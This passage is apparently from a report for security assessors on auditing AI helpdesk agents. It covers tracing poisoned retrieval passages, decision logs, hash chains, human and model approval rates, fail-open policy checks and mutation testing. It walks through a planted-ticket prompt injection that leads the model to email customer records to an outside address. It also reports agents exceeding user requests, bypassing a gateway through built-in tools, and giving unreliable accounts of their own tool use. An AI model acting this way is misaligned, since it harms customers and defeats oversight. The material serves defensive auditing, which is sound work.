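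The survey found three gaps. Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, blocking actions and auditing. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain from source to result. Published descriptions of these systems rarely report any protection against someone altering the records later. The third gap is the most serious for an assessor, because the organization being assessed usually controls the log.

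Their method limits how widely these findings apply. The team started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations in both directions instead of searching a database, and no second person independently coded the results. They caution that a work may exist even if it is absent from their tables. A system's published description may also omit protections the system has for its records, so the assessor should ask the vendor about them directly.

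### Tracing a bad output to its text

Several research teams have built software that traces a bad output to the passage that caused it. Most of their experiments use falsehoods planted in documents, such as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, and only some include injected instructions.

In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer a user has reported. It retrieves five passages for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It removes flagged passages and searches again until five unflagged ones remain.

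The team tested this on three public collections of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each attack on each collection and five planted passages per question. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly. The range was 98.2% to 99.6% for the one attack of the three that used injected instructions, but those instructions only told the model to give a wrong answer.

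The researchers also tried the cruder method of asking the answering model which passages it had used, and this worked just as well against the injected instructions. The model's explanations identified the planted passages with 99.1% to 100% accuracy, compared with 83.4% to 91.2% when the passages contained falsehoods instead of instructions. These results are a poor reason to trust a model's citations, because the attack did not tell the model to misreport its sources.

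RAGForensics has a related weakness because its judge is a language model that reads the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues tried to mislead the judge by adding either a claim that the passage leads to the correct answer or the correct answer itself, and accuracy never fell below 96.4%. Neither version told the judge to clear the passage, which is an obvious attack for an informed attacker to try.

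*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which checks passages before the model answers and doesn't need a reported error. TRACE calculates which words in each passage most affect the probability that the model will begin "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur across several passages and pass a second check, it raises an alarm. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so the shop couldn't run it on a model it reaches only through a vendor's interface.

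Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models, using the same three question collections and five planted falsehoods per question. At a balanced setting, averaged over three of the models, TRACE caught 88.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean searches. It took about one second per question on two models and nine on another, while RAGForensics took between five and seventeen seconds. Speed is TRACE's main advantage, but its false alarms are a problem where attacks are rare. If one search in a thousand contained planted text, that setting would produce about 130 false alarms for every attack.

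TRACE also raises false alarms when genuine passages agree. Its false alarm rate rose to 39.2% on 17 sets of genuine passages, each with at least three that directly supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen. They say its tested scope excludes attacks that use a single planted document, which would include the attack through the shop's lone ticket.

Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter comes closest to testing influence, because it masks part of the logged input and runs the model again. It starts with whole passages and narrows the search to sentences, phrases and finally a few characters. Each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases, followed by up to six narrowing steps, and the default limit is three rounds. Every test requires another model call, so the method is practical for a suspicious run but not for every question.

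The experiments covered two question collections, five attacks and six models, all with planted wrong answers. RAGCharacter's average score, where 1 is a perfect match with the planted characters, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the other, depending on the attack. But these scores measure the accuracy of the span it reports, which it finds mainly by searching the passage for the wrong answer's words. It uses masking to identify the span that changes the output separately. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour attacks that state the wrong answer outright. An instruction to "look up recent tickets" may share no words with the email that results.

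The tests of AttnTrace did include injected instructions. AttnTrace uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each part of the input affects each word of the output. The researchers inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in texts averaging more than 10,000 words. Tracing took about ten seconds per case, compared with more than a hundred for *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method that repeatedly changes the input. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for planted falsehoods, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked out were planted, and it found 95% of the planted passages. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM. If the original model is closed, AttnTrace uses an open model as a stand-in, so its result describes what influenced the stand-in rather than the original.

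All these experiments traced text that a model wrote, not tool calls. The shop can still apply the replay idea to its email, provided it kept the exact input and can still run the same version of the model. Investigators would disconnect the real tools, then run the recorded input *x* repeatedly, both with the suspect passage *p* and without it. If *a* is a request to email the outside address, the passage's influence is

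*I*(*p*) = P(*a* | *x*) − P(*a* | *x* without *p*)

If the model generates a request to send the email in 14 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it, the estimate is 0.7, which is strong evidence that the ticket caused the request. A single pair of runs would not be enough, because model output is usually partly random. Removing one passage at a time can also mislead. If the stranger filed two tickets with the same instruction, either might be enough to trigger the email, and each would then look harmless when only that one was removed. Investigators should therefore also remove all the passages from account 90417 together.

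## Tool permission logs

A replay can show that the planted ticket makes the model request the email, but not what the policy check did with that request at the time. The assessor needs the decision record for that, which is the log entry for one policy check. The software that intercepts tool calls should write an entry every time it runs the check, including when it denies a call or waits for a person to approve one. Together, these entries form the tool permission log.

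### The fields of a decision record

Suppose the shop has switched its check back on and starts a new log on 2 April 2026. That morning a search finds the planted ticket again, and the model again asks to email customer records to the outside address. A quarter of an hour later, another employee asks for a refund large enough to need a team leader's approval. The first two entries might look like this:

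| Field | Denied email | Approved refund |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 1, 2 April 2026, 10:17:05 | 2, 2 April 2026, 10:31:40 |
| Request behind the call | Run 6093: "Has this customer's refund gone out?" | Run 6095: "Refund the toaster on this ticket" |
| Identity | Employee 112, through the helpdesk assistant | Employee 87, through the helpdesk assistant |
| Delegated authority | May email the customer on the open ticket | May refund up to £50, or more with a team leader's approval |
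| Tool | Send email | Issue refund |
| Arguments | To: the outside address. Copy: none. Body: hash beginning b20d, text in a separate store | Order 66120, £64.00, to the original card |
| Policy version | 14 | 14 |
| Verdict of each rule | Tool permitted: pass. Every recipient is the customer: fail | Tool permitted: pass. Order belongs to the customer: pass. Approval for amount over £50: pass |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |
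| Reason | Recipient is not the customer | All rules passed |
| Approval | None requested | Team leader 9, 10:31:22, for this order and amount, one use |
| Outcome | Email tool did not run | Payment service accepted the refund |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also lists most of these fields. If the log omitted the employee's request, a reviewer who saw an email to a strange address couldn't tell whether the employee had asked for it.

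*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the actions and data that the request justifies, and it is valid only for one user, session and policy version. The system derives it only from the signed-in user's message, so text in a ticket cannot add a permission. However, the system can still misinterpret what the user meant. In trials with real models, it wrongly accepted between 9% and 27% of unsafe requests by the paper's measure, though only as drafts, and no unsafe action was executed. The log should therefore keep the user's own words next to the certificate.

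Delegated authority is harder to record when agents pass tasks to each other. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo and a second agent charges $847 to the user's card, under a $1,500 limit. The payment service receives valid credentials, but there is no standard way to send it the user's original, narrower permission. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

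The identity field in entry 1 lists an employee who did nothing wrong. To find the attacker, a reviewer has to look up the run number in the provenance records.

A log should record a verdict for each rule, because a check can reach "allow" for a bad reason. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a check called ScopeGate, which tests in turn whether the policy covers the tool, whether the arguments are on a permitted list, whether a payment is under its ceiling and whether the call is protected against accidental repeats. An early version let through payments whose amount was the special value "not a number". Computers treat "not a number is greater than fifty" as false, so the amount never counted as over the ceiling. A reviewer could spot that mistake in a log that records the amount with the ceiling rule's verdict, but not in one that records only "allow".

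### Why a list of successful calls proves little

Suppose the shop logs only the calls that went through and shows the assessor 400 emails, all to the right customers. The log would be the same if the permission check had refused a dozen emails to strangers, if no injected instruction had reached the model, or if the check had been off and nobody had attacked. Entry 1 is better evidence because it records a forbidden request and its refusal. If the log has no denials, the assessor has to send the check forbidden requests to see how it handles them.

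Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested their software, which writes a record whenever data moves within an agent, for example when it reads a web page, saves a note or calls a tool. They compared these records with simpler logs on 240 test runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the full records revealed 98.3%, and neither produced a false alarm. In one kind of fault, the agent returned to an earlier state and reused an old approval. Both calls look normal in a list, and only a count of how often the agent has used the approval shows that the second is a fault.

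A third log, in OpenTelemetry's format for AI systems, revealed 23.3% of the faults and produced false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs. It held no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unauthorised. Shah and Kathrotia designed their own format to capture the kinds of fault they planted, so the size of the gap does not indicate how large it would be in other systems.

### The model's own account and signed receipts

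The assistant's own account of what it did can't replace the shop's log. That account is a self-report, like the model's citations, and the ticket can contain an instruction to leave out the email. The model may also get the facts wrong without any attack. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness, the ordinary code that runs between calls to the model, write every record to a store that the agent cannot change.

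Anthropic takes a similar precaution in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model can approve or block actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) explains that this model reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's prose, so that it judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to its input, the model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond the user's request.

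A reviewer can compare a model's account of its tool use with signed tool receipts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the software that runs each tool also creates a receipt. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few facts such as senders' names. The software signs it with an HMAC, a short code computed from the data and a secret key that the model doesn't have. If the assistant claims to have run a search that has no receipt, NabaOS flags the claim. If a search found three tickets and the assistant reports five, its number won't match the receipt.

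Basu tested this on 1,200 artificial responses with planted falsehoods and 600 clean ones, and reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. It detected invented tool calls most often (94.2%) and invented web sources least often (78.4%). But the test contained equal numbers of each of the six kinds of falsehood, and their detection rates average only 87%, so the 91% figure looks too high.

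The signature also doesn't cover the number of results. Basu writes that changing this number would invalidate the signature, but the published formula includes only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Somebody with access to the stored receipts could change three results to five, and the signature would still be valid. A reviewer would need the original output to notice the change.

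For the helpdesk, a receipt is good evidence for the outcome field because it shows that a tool ran and what it returned, but it doesn't show that anyone had permission to run it. A valid receipt for the March email would only confirm that the customer records had left the shop. Basu also excludes cases where a compromised tool returns false data and still gets a valid receipt, or where someone steals the key and forges one.

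### A hash chain on three entries

An assessor needs to know whether anyone has changed a log entry since it was recorded. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that links its log entries by hashes and runs the policy check on a separate computer that the agent has no credentials for.

Suppose entry 3 is an ordinary email to a customer. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the contents of the three entries in a fixed format, *h*₀ an agreed starting value and H the hash function SHA-256. The gateway computes

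*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, 1, *c*₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, 2, *c*₂)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, 3, *c*₃)

and stores each entry with its number, its own hash and the hash before it. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

Now suppose the team leader never approved the refund, and a month later an administrator adds the approval to entry 2. What a reviewer finds on recomputing the chain depends on how thorough the administrator was:

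- If the administrator changed only the contents, the recomputed hash of entry 2 differs from the stored *h*₂.
- If the administrator replaced *h*₂ too, entry 3 still holds the old *h*₂ as its predecessor, and the link breaks there.
- If the administrator deleted entry 2 instead, the numbering jumps from 1 to 3.
- If the administrator rewrote entry 2 and then recomputed every later hash and link, the whole chain checks out.

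The complete rewrite is detectable only if somebody kept a copy of the original *h*₃ where the administrator couldn't reach it. That copy would also reveal that entry 3 had been cut off the end, which the chain alone wouldn't show because the two remaining entries are still valid. Kodathala's gateway outputs the latest hash so that operators can store it in a public log or in storage that can't be altered. If the shop does this every midnight, the administrator can still rewrite an afternoon's entries before midnight. An assessor who starts work early enough can ask the shop to send the latest hash every day.

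A log with an intact chain can still be missing actions. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on beside the gateway, the model carried out the sensitive action through those tools without ever calling the gateway. The log would pass every check but contain no trace of the action. Testing can find this kind of gap in the evidence. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and access keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials.

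The gateway also requires a signature on each user message and links every tool call to the latest verified message. This stops a stranger who claims in a shared chat to be the owner. It doesn't stop the planted ticket, because a real employee's question starts the run, and Kodathala acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and call rates limit such an attack. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a list of permitted payees blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. When there was no attack, this cut the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

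These signatures are evidence only for people who trust the operator. They are HMACs, and the gateway holds the same keys as the employees, so the shop could forge a message from employee 87. With public-key signatures, only the employee would hold the signing key, but the shop would have more keys to manage. Kodathala's gateway also issues a receipt for each accepted message, as a QR code that survives most screenshots and cropping. The receipt covers the user, the message and its content, so it does not prove that the gateway later allowed a particular refund.

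### What an approval proves

If the log is intact, entry 2 proves that somebody using team leader 9's account approved a refund at 10:31. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that the holder of a key signed something from proving that the person intended the particular effect. They regard the second as an open problem, because a person usually approves a goal and the model then decides which tool calls to make.

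The shop can narrow this gap by recording exactly what the team leader approved:

- **The arguments.** As in AGATE, a high-risk approval in Zhu and Wang's design covers only the exact arguments, so approval to delete record 123 fails for record 124.
- **The scope.** In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI. An entry that only reads "approved" could mean either.
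- **The number of uses.** Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which agents that retried a task or restarted after a crash used one approval several times.
- **The prompt.** "Approve refund?" is weaker evidence than a prompt that displayed the order, the amount and the card.

None of this shows that the team leader read the prompt, and figures from coding agents suggest that many people don't read such prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. High acceptance rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

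Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a team leader who answers for the shop's money. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within a session is a good reason to ask how many prompts the team leader sees in a day.

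Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used the mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command starting with "python", which covers almost any program. Automatic approval seems to become more common with experience. An Anthropic study from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A log should identify standing permissions and show when someone granted them, because "approved" may otherwise refer to a click from last year.

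The approver may be a model rather than a person. OpenAI's Auto-review passes requests to a second model, which approves about 99% of them. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers misled it. Anthropic's reviewer model let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as consent to the new action. A human auditor can make the same mistake if the log doesn't state the scope of each approval.

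Reviewers could give each prompt more attention if there were fewer of them. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code work freely within a restricted area had cut prompts by 84% in internal use. The shop could get a similar effect by letting fixed rules decide small refunds. Attackers can also increase the number of prompts, and Zhu and Wang list floods of plausible requests, meant to tire reviewers out, among the threats to their system. A planted ticket that triggers thirty refund requests on a busy Friday might get one approved. The assessor can ask for each approver's approval rate and the time between each prompt and the click. Repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale, with an obviously wrong refund in the team leader's queue and the payment service disconnected, would be even more informative.

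### What common frameworks leave out

Developers often build assistants on ready-made frameworks and may assume that the framework checks the model's tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a fixed check that compares argument values with a policy before a call runs and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. None of the three included such a check by default.

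All three do limit which tools the model can call. LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the input has the right form, which a refund of £6,400 does, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run at each step and can log the call, but a callback's return value doesn't stop the call. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate denied the same request.

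The audit covers particular versions of public code. Stripe's own servers may make further checks, and developers can add a policy check or a human approval step to any of the frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic was also presenting a product of the kind the frameworks lack. *Delegation Without Trust* (September 2026) describes the audit as independent of its own work. The paper examines the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. It also compares nine standards for identity and delegation, and finds a gap in both the standards and the frameworks.

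If a framework makes no decision about a tool call, its trace might show that a £64 refund succeeded, but it would contain no rule, verdict or policy version for that call. Failed attempts can also go unrecorded. According to Mellafe Zuvic, when the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but raises no security event. If the shop had removed the email tool, a ticket could keep prompting the model to use it without anyone noticing.

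General monitoring tools record only part of the evidence an assessor needs. Shah and Kathrotia found that common tracing formats record times, component roles and tool call identifiers, but not the trust labels on data or how many times an agent has used an approval. They also cite a study that replayed existing collections of agent runs and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. An assessor whose client uses one of these frameworks should ask which added component makes the decisions, and then look for its records.

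### The privacy cost of a full log

If the log stores every argument in full, entry 1 contains a second copy of what the stranger tried to steal, and auditors and engineers can read it. Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target because it may contain the user's task, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers and hashes in the record and the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access. Their records averaged 524 bytes. An ordinary hash does little to hide an email address, because anyone with a list of customers can hash every address on it and look for a match. They therefore propose hashing identifiers with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can compute the hashes. Surapani and colleagues add limits on who may read the log, for what purpose, and how long the shop keeps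 it. They also add differential privacy, which puts random noise into results so that they reveal little about any one person. Noise is suitable for a monthly count of denials, but a reviewer investigating entry 1 needs the real entry.

Customers may also ask the shop to erase their data, and deleting an entry would break the chain. To avoid this, aiAuthZ computes each entry's hash from the decision and a digest of the content, and stores the content in encrypted fields that are not hashed. To erase the content, the gateway empties those fields, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the erasure. A reviewer can still verify that the check denied an email on 2 April, but can no longer read the message.

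An assessor should check what data remains after erasure. Some of aiAuthZ's reason codes include the argument that broke the rule, such as "path_denied:/etc/passwd", so a similar code for emails could leave a customer's email address in the log. Kodathala's gateway encrypts everything under one master key and erases data by emptying the fields, without destroying the key, so anyone who holds the key could still read an older backup.

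Erasure can also remove the evidence of where text still in use came from. If the assistant saved a note after reading the planted ticket, Shah and Kathrotia would have the shop keep the source text for as long as the note exists. If the shop erases the source text, it should also delete the note, or the injected instruction will stay in the assistant's memory with no record of its origin.

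## Tests of policy enforcement

If the permission log contains no request for a £6,400 refund, an assessor can send one to the policy check without going through the language model. The shop's check, like Progent, applies fixed rules to a tool's name and arguments, so it should return the same decision whenever it gets the same request. A language model is much harder to test because its answers vary between runs.

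These tests show what happens once the assistant has asked for a refund. They don't measure how often a planted ticket gets it to ask, which requires attacking the whole system. A tester should look at the verdict, whether any money moved, and the decision record, because the software around the check can ignore a correct verdict or fail to log it.

### Three methods, one refund limit

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the assistant may never refund more than £100, even with a team leader's approval. In conformance testing, somebody writes down the correct result for each case in advance, and the tester compares it with what the system does. A dummy payment service stands in for the real one. Every request below carries a valid approval, so only the new rule can cause a denial:

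| Refund requested | Verdict | Dummy payment service | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40.00 | Allow | Receives £40.00 once | One entry, all rules passed |
| £100.00 | Allow | Receives £100.00 once | One entry, all rules passed |
| £100.01 | Deny | Receives nothing | One entry, over the limit |
| No amount | Deny | Receives nothing | One entry, amount missing |
| "Not a number" | Deny | Receives nothing | One entry, amount invalid |

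The last case comes from the mistake Mellafe Zuvic found in an early version of ScopeGate. The two permitted refunds matter as much as the denials, because a check that refused everything would pass the other three cases.

In differential testing, the tester sends the same request through two parts of the system that should behave alike and compares the outcomes, without having to specify the expected result. If the shop enforces its limit both in the assistant's code and at a gateway in front of the payment service, a refund request for £100.01 should fail at both. If the gateway rounded amounts to whole pounds before checking the policy, it would allow the refund, and the mismatch would expose the fault. The test would miss the fault if both places rounded amounts this way.

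Mutation testing measures the quality of the tests. The tester makes a small deliberate change to the software and reruns the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. Changing "more than £100" to "£100 or more" produces a mutant that wrongly refuses a refund of exactly £100. The table's second case would fail and so "kill" the mutant, but it would survive tests of only £40 and £640 refunds. Some survivors are harmless "equivalent mutants", which behave exactly like the original software. If the software counts whole pence, for example, changing "more than 10,000" to "at least 10,001" has no effect that a test could detect.

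Tests that include the model can require many runs. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) changed the tool permissions, restrictions and handovers of multi-agent systems, producing a pool of 1,084 mutants. They ran each test three times and took a majority vote, which required 29,601 agent runs. Without the model, the shop could run its refund cases in seconds.

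A perfect conformance score can be very weak evidence that controls work in the field. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) planted 10 altered files, 15 excessive tool permissions and 20 forbidden commands or paths, and the controls caught all of them. However, Madatha built each violation to match a particular detector and warns that the results "carry no information about field effectiveness". The results do show that the detectors work as written, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on them.

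### One policy at four enforcement points

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) applied all three methods to Oathpost, a system that checks agents' tool calls. Shaw designed and built Oathpost, wrote its tests and chose the faults to plant in it, so someone with no stake in the result needs to repeat the study.

An operator can connect Oathpost to an agent in four places:

- a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own code
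- a gateway in front of a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol
- a proxy that handles the agent's web traffic
- a hook, which is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call

All four enforcement points send their requests to the same policy check. It evaluates each request with two separate rule engines, makes no decision if the engines differ on which rules failed, and writes the decision record before it responds. Shaw tested whether one policy had the same effect at all four points, using the wrapper as the baseline.

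The tests started from 186 hand-written cases. Shaw added 1,360 generated ones, built around inputs that programs are known to handle differently, such as very large whole numbers, numbers stored as text, look-alike letters and alternative spellings of a network address. The generated cases had no expected results and passed if the enforcement points agreed. For each call, the test software recorded the query that reached the policy check and the response it returned. A dummy tool recorded whether it had run, and the software then compared these records with Oathpost's log.

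The gateway, proxy and hook each produced the same outcome as the wrapper whenever they could carry a case and obtained a decision. Each of three runs made 1,865 such comparisons, and all of them matched on the decision, the verdict of every rule, any changes to the arguments and the risk level. The log held exactly one matching entry per call.

The hook returned no decision in five generated cases. One of them requested 10³⁰ search results, although the test policy capped the number at 100. The other three enforcement points passed this request to the policy check, which denied it and recorded the denial. The hook never called the check. It first measured the size of the input with a library that accepts whole numbers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, about nine quadrillion. When the library returned an error, the hook treated the input as too long and stopped, on the assumption that the policy check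 would also deny it.

The policy and the software that evaluated it were both correct. None of the hand-written cases contained such a number, and an earlier test of large values had covered only the wrapper and the proxy. An assessor should therefore ask about any code that handles a request before the policy check, such as size limits and format checks.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

When the system couldn't get a usable decision on a call, a setting called the fail mode determined what happened next. A fail-closed system refuses the call, while a fail-open system lets it continue, usually with an alert.

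When Oathpost was set to fail closed, the hook refused the oversized request. That was safe, but there was no decision record, and the reason given to the agent was wrong. When Oathpost was set to fail open, the hook returned no verdict and added one to a counter of evidence gaps. An evidence gap is an action that took place without a matching decision record, but Oathpost's counter also includes calls that something else may have stopped later. Whether the call would have run depended on the coding agent's own permission prompts, which Shaw did not test because the test covered only the hook, with a stand-in for the policy check.

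Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles whose policy is set to "enforce". The shop's security manager could show an assessor that setting in the policy file, but any fault in the hook would still let refunds through unchecked. The assessor needs to check the fail mode at every enforcement point, then disconnect the policy check in a test system and send a refund request.

The choice to allow or block a call when a policy check fails can also be hidden in code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional policy enforcer in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. According to the paper, the code allows the call in five of its six possible outcomes, including when the reply is empty or unreadable and when the request fails. Two later safeguards would refuse a call if the enforcer reported an error, but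 the enforcer turns every error into an ordinary "allow", so neither takes effect.

Failing closed reduces availability. In a second Oathpost study, *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) measured this by making real calls through the wrapper in one-minute runs and shutting down the database for twenty seconds of each. Over five runs, the fail-closed role made 2,183 calls. Oathpost refused 199 of them, and none ran without a recorded "allow". All 1,888 calls made by the fail-open role ran, 62 of them with only a marker showing that no decision existed. The shop would probably accept a short interruption to refunds, but it might prefer to fail open for searches of its own wiki.

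The same study tested whether the log stayed complete when parts of the system crashed, froze, slowed down or ran out of space. In 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw found no decision that had reached a client but was missing from the log. Shaw then deliberately weakened the system to check that the test could detect a loss, letting the database confirm each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes now erased from the log seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one loss in each of five runs. The hash chain still verified every time because the lost entries were the newest, so the losses could be detected only from the clients' own lists. Shaw gives the example of an agent paying out a $450 refund with no record left of the permission.

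Errors in the other direction were more common. The log held 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client would have stopped waiting. An "allow" in the log is therefore weak evidence that a refund took place, and the assessor should check for the refund in the payment service's records. Even a complete log covers only actions that pass through the control's enforcement point, so an assessor should compare it with an independent system record, as Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari did in *guardscope* (2026).

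### What Oathpost's tests missed

In the four-point study, Shaw also planted ten types of fault at the gateway, proxy and hook. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference. One type of fault, which removed the arguments from a request before the policy check, applied to 217 cases and changed the answer in 120 of them. In the other 97, the test software detected the fault only by comparing the recorded request with the one the caller had sent.

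The shop could have the same problem. Suppose its gateway drops the amount from every refund request before passing it to the policy check, and a trainee with no refund rights asks for £640. The check denies the request because of the trainee's role, so a test that looks only at the decision passes. Later the shop gives trainees refund rights and relies on the £100 limit to contain mistakes. If the check skips the limit when the amount is missing, the £640 refund goes through. A test that recorded the request the check received, as well as its decision, would have found the fault before anyone relied on the limit.

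Shaw's mutation tests covered the two rule engines and the code they share. Of 350 mutants, 343 produced a result. The engines disagreed on at least one case for 228 of those (66%), so the live system would have refused to decide. Another 86 (25%) survived every case.

At most 25% of this set of changes were faults that the tests missed, because an unknown number of the survivors are equivalent mutants. In one engine, 21 of the 45 survivors removed a check for whether a role exists, which later lines often made unnecessary. Others revealed real gaps in the tests, such as having no case at the exact limit on file path length. Shaw sorted the survivors by reading the code and calls the result "a judgement and not a proof". An assessor should ask for the list of survivors and the explanation for each, since the percentage doesn't distinguish harmless changes from missing tests.

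Five mutants in the shared code changed both engines' answers in the same way, so the engines still agreed, and only the expected results in the hand-written cases exposed the errors. Generated cases are easy to produce, and they found the fault in the hook, but they can't replace cases with expected results written by a person who knows the correct answer.

The tests also left much of the policy untried at some enforcement points. Of the 1,540 cases that the policy check could evaluate, the hook could not carry 1,188, or 77%:

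| Enforcement point | Cases compared with the wrapper | Cases it could not carry | Of these, due only to the test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 878 |
| Proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 | 857 |

Most of the hook's gap came from Shaw's test software, which presented every tool as an outside service with no stated destination. A real coding agent also has its own file and web tools, and the hook can work out where calls to those tools are going. The remaining 331 cases reflect limits of the hook itself. For example, it cannot report when a login expires. Shaw's tests listed all of these cases as untested and counted none as a pass.

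The untested cases were concentrated in the rules about where data may go. Of the 859 cases for these rules, only 3 reached the policy check through the hook, while 831 reached it through the proxy. When a request arrives without a destination, Oathpost marks the destination rule "not applicable" and allows the call. If the shop kept a list of approved email domains but enforced it at a point that never received the recipient's address, the list would have no effect. For each rule, the assessor should ask to see a test in which the rule blocked a call at the enforcement point the shop uses.

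### What a gate can and cannot determine

A vendor could tune its rules until they pass a fixed list of cases. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, looked for this weakness in a gate that allows an agent's computer commands, denies them, or refers them to a person. In two rounds, the gate correctly decided all 61 cases in a fixed table. Jing then made 50 changes to the gate's logic, and the tests detected 46.

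Jing traced three of the four surviving mutants to missing test cases. For example, no case declared a file path that ran through a link to another location, so the tests didn't check whether the gate followed such links. Whether the fourth mutant survived depended on which files were in the test folder. Deleting one decoy file raised the score from 92% to 94% with no change to the gate or the tests. A mutation score is therefore hard to compare with any other without a description of the test environment.

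An earlier round of tests compared only verdicts and missed six changes that altered only the stated reason. Comparing the reasons as well exposed five of them. The shop needs this comparison whenever two rules can refuse the same request. If a £640 refund also belongs to the wrong customer, the check will deny it even when a fault means the £100 limit isn't enforced, and only the missing reason will reveal the fault.

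Jing also found that the gate could fail open. When its software could not interpret a malformed command, it passed on an empty list of arguments, so the gate did not refuse the command. Jing changed the software so that such commands are now refused.

Jing ran 65 command scripts with and without the gate and compared the files before and after to measure the scripts' effects. Twenty-five scripts that the policy forbade had visible effects without the gate, but none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When Jing also blocked every command that the gate would have referred to a person, all eight harmless scripts stopped. The gate had referred comment lines and other wrapping around the commands, and removing the wrapping fixed the problem.

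In one early pass of these experiments, the gate seemed to let a forbidden script through, but Jing had not fully restored the test system after the previous pass. In a pass without the gate, one script erased the results file, and 47 earlier results were lost. Testers should reset the system before each pass and keep the results in a location the test cases can't write to.

The gate checks each command separately and only for effects on files, so it can't use what an earlier command established or assess effects elsewhere, such as on a network. Those limits would remain even if it passed every test in the table. Jing also acknowledges that one person wrote the cases, rules and mutations, so the same oversight may affect all three.

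### The same action in a different written form

Some products use a language model, often called a guard, to approve or block tool calls. Its decision can depend on how the agent writes the request. For example, the guard might treat a refund request in JSON, a standard format of named fields, differently from a line of code that does the same thing.

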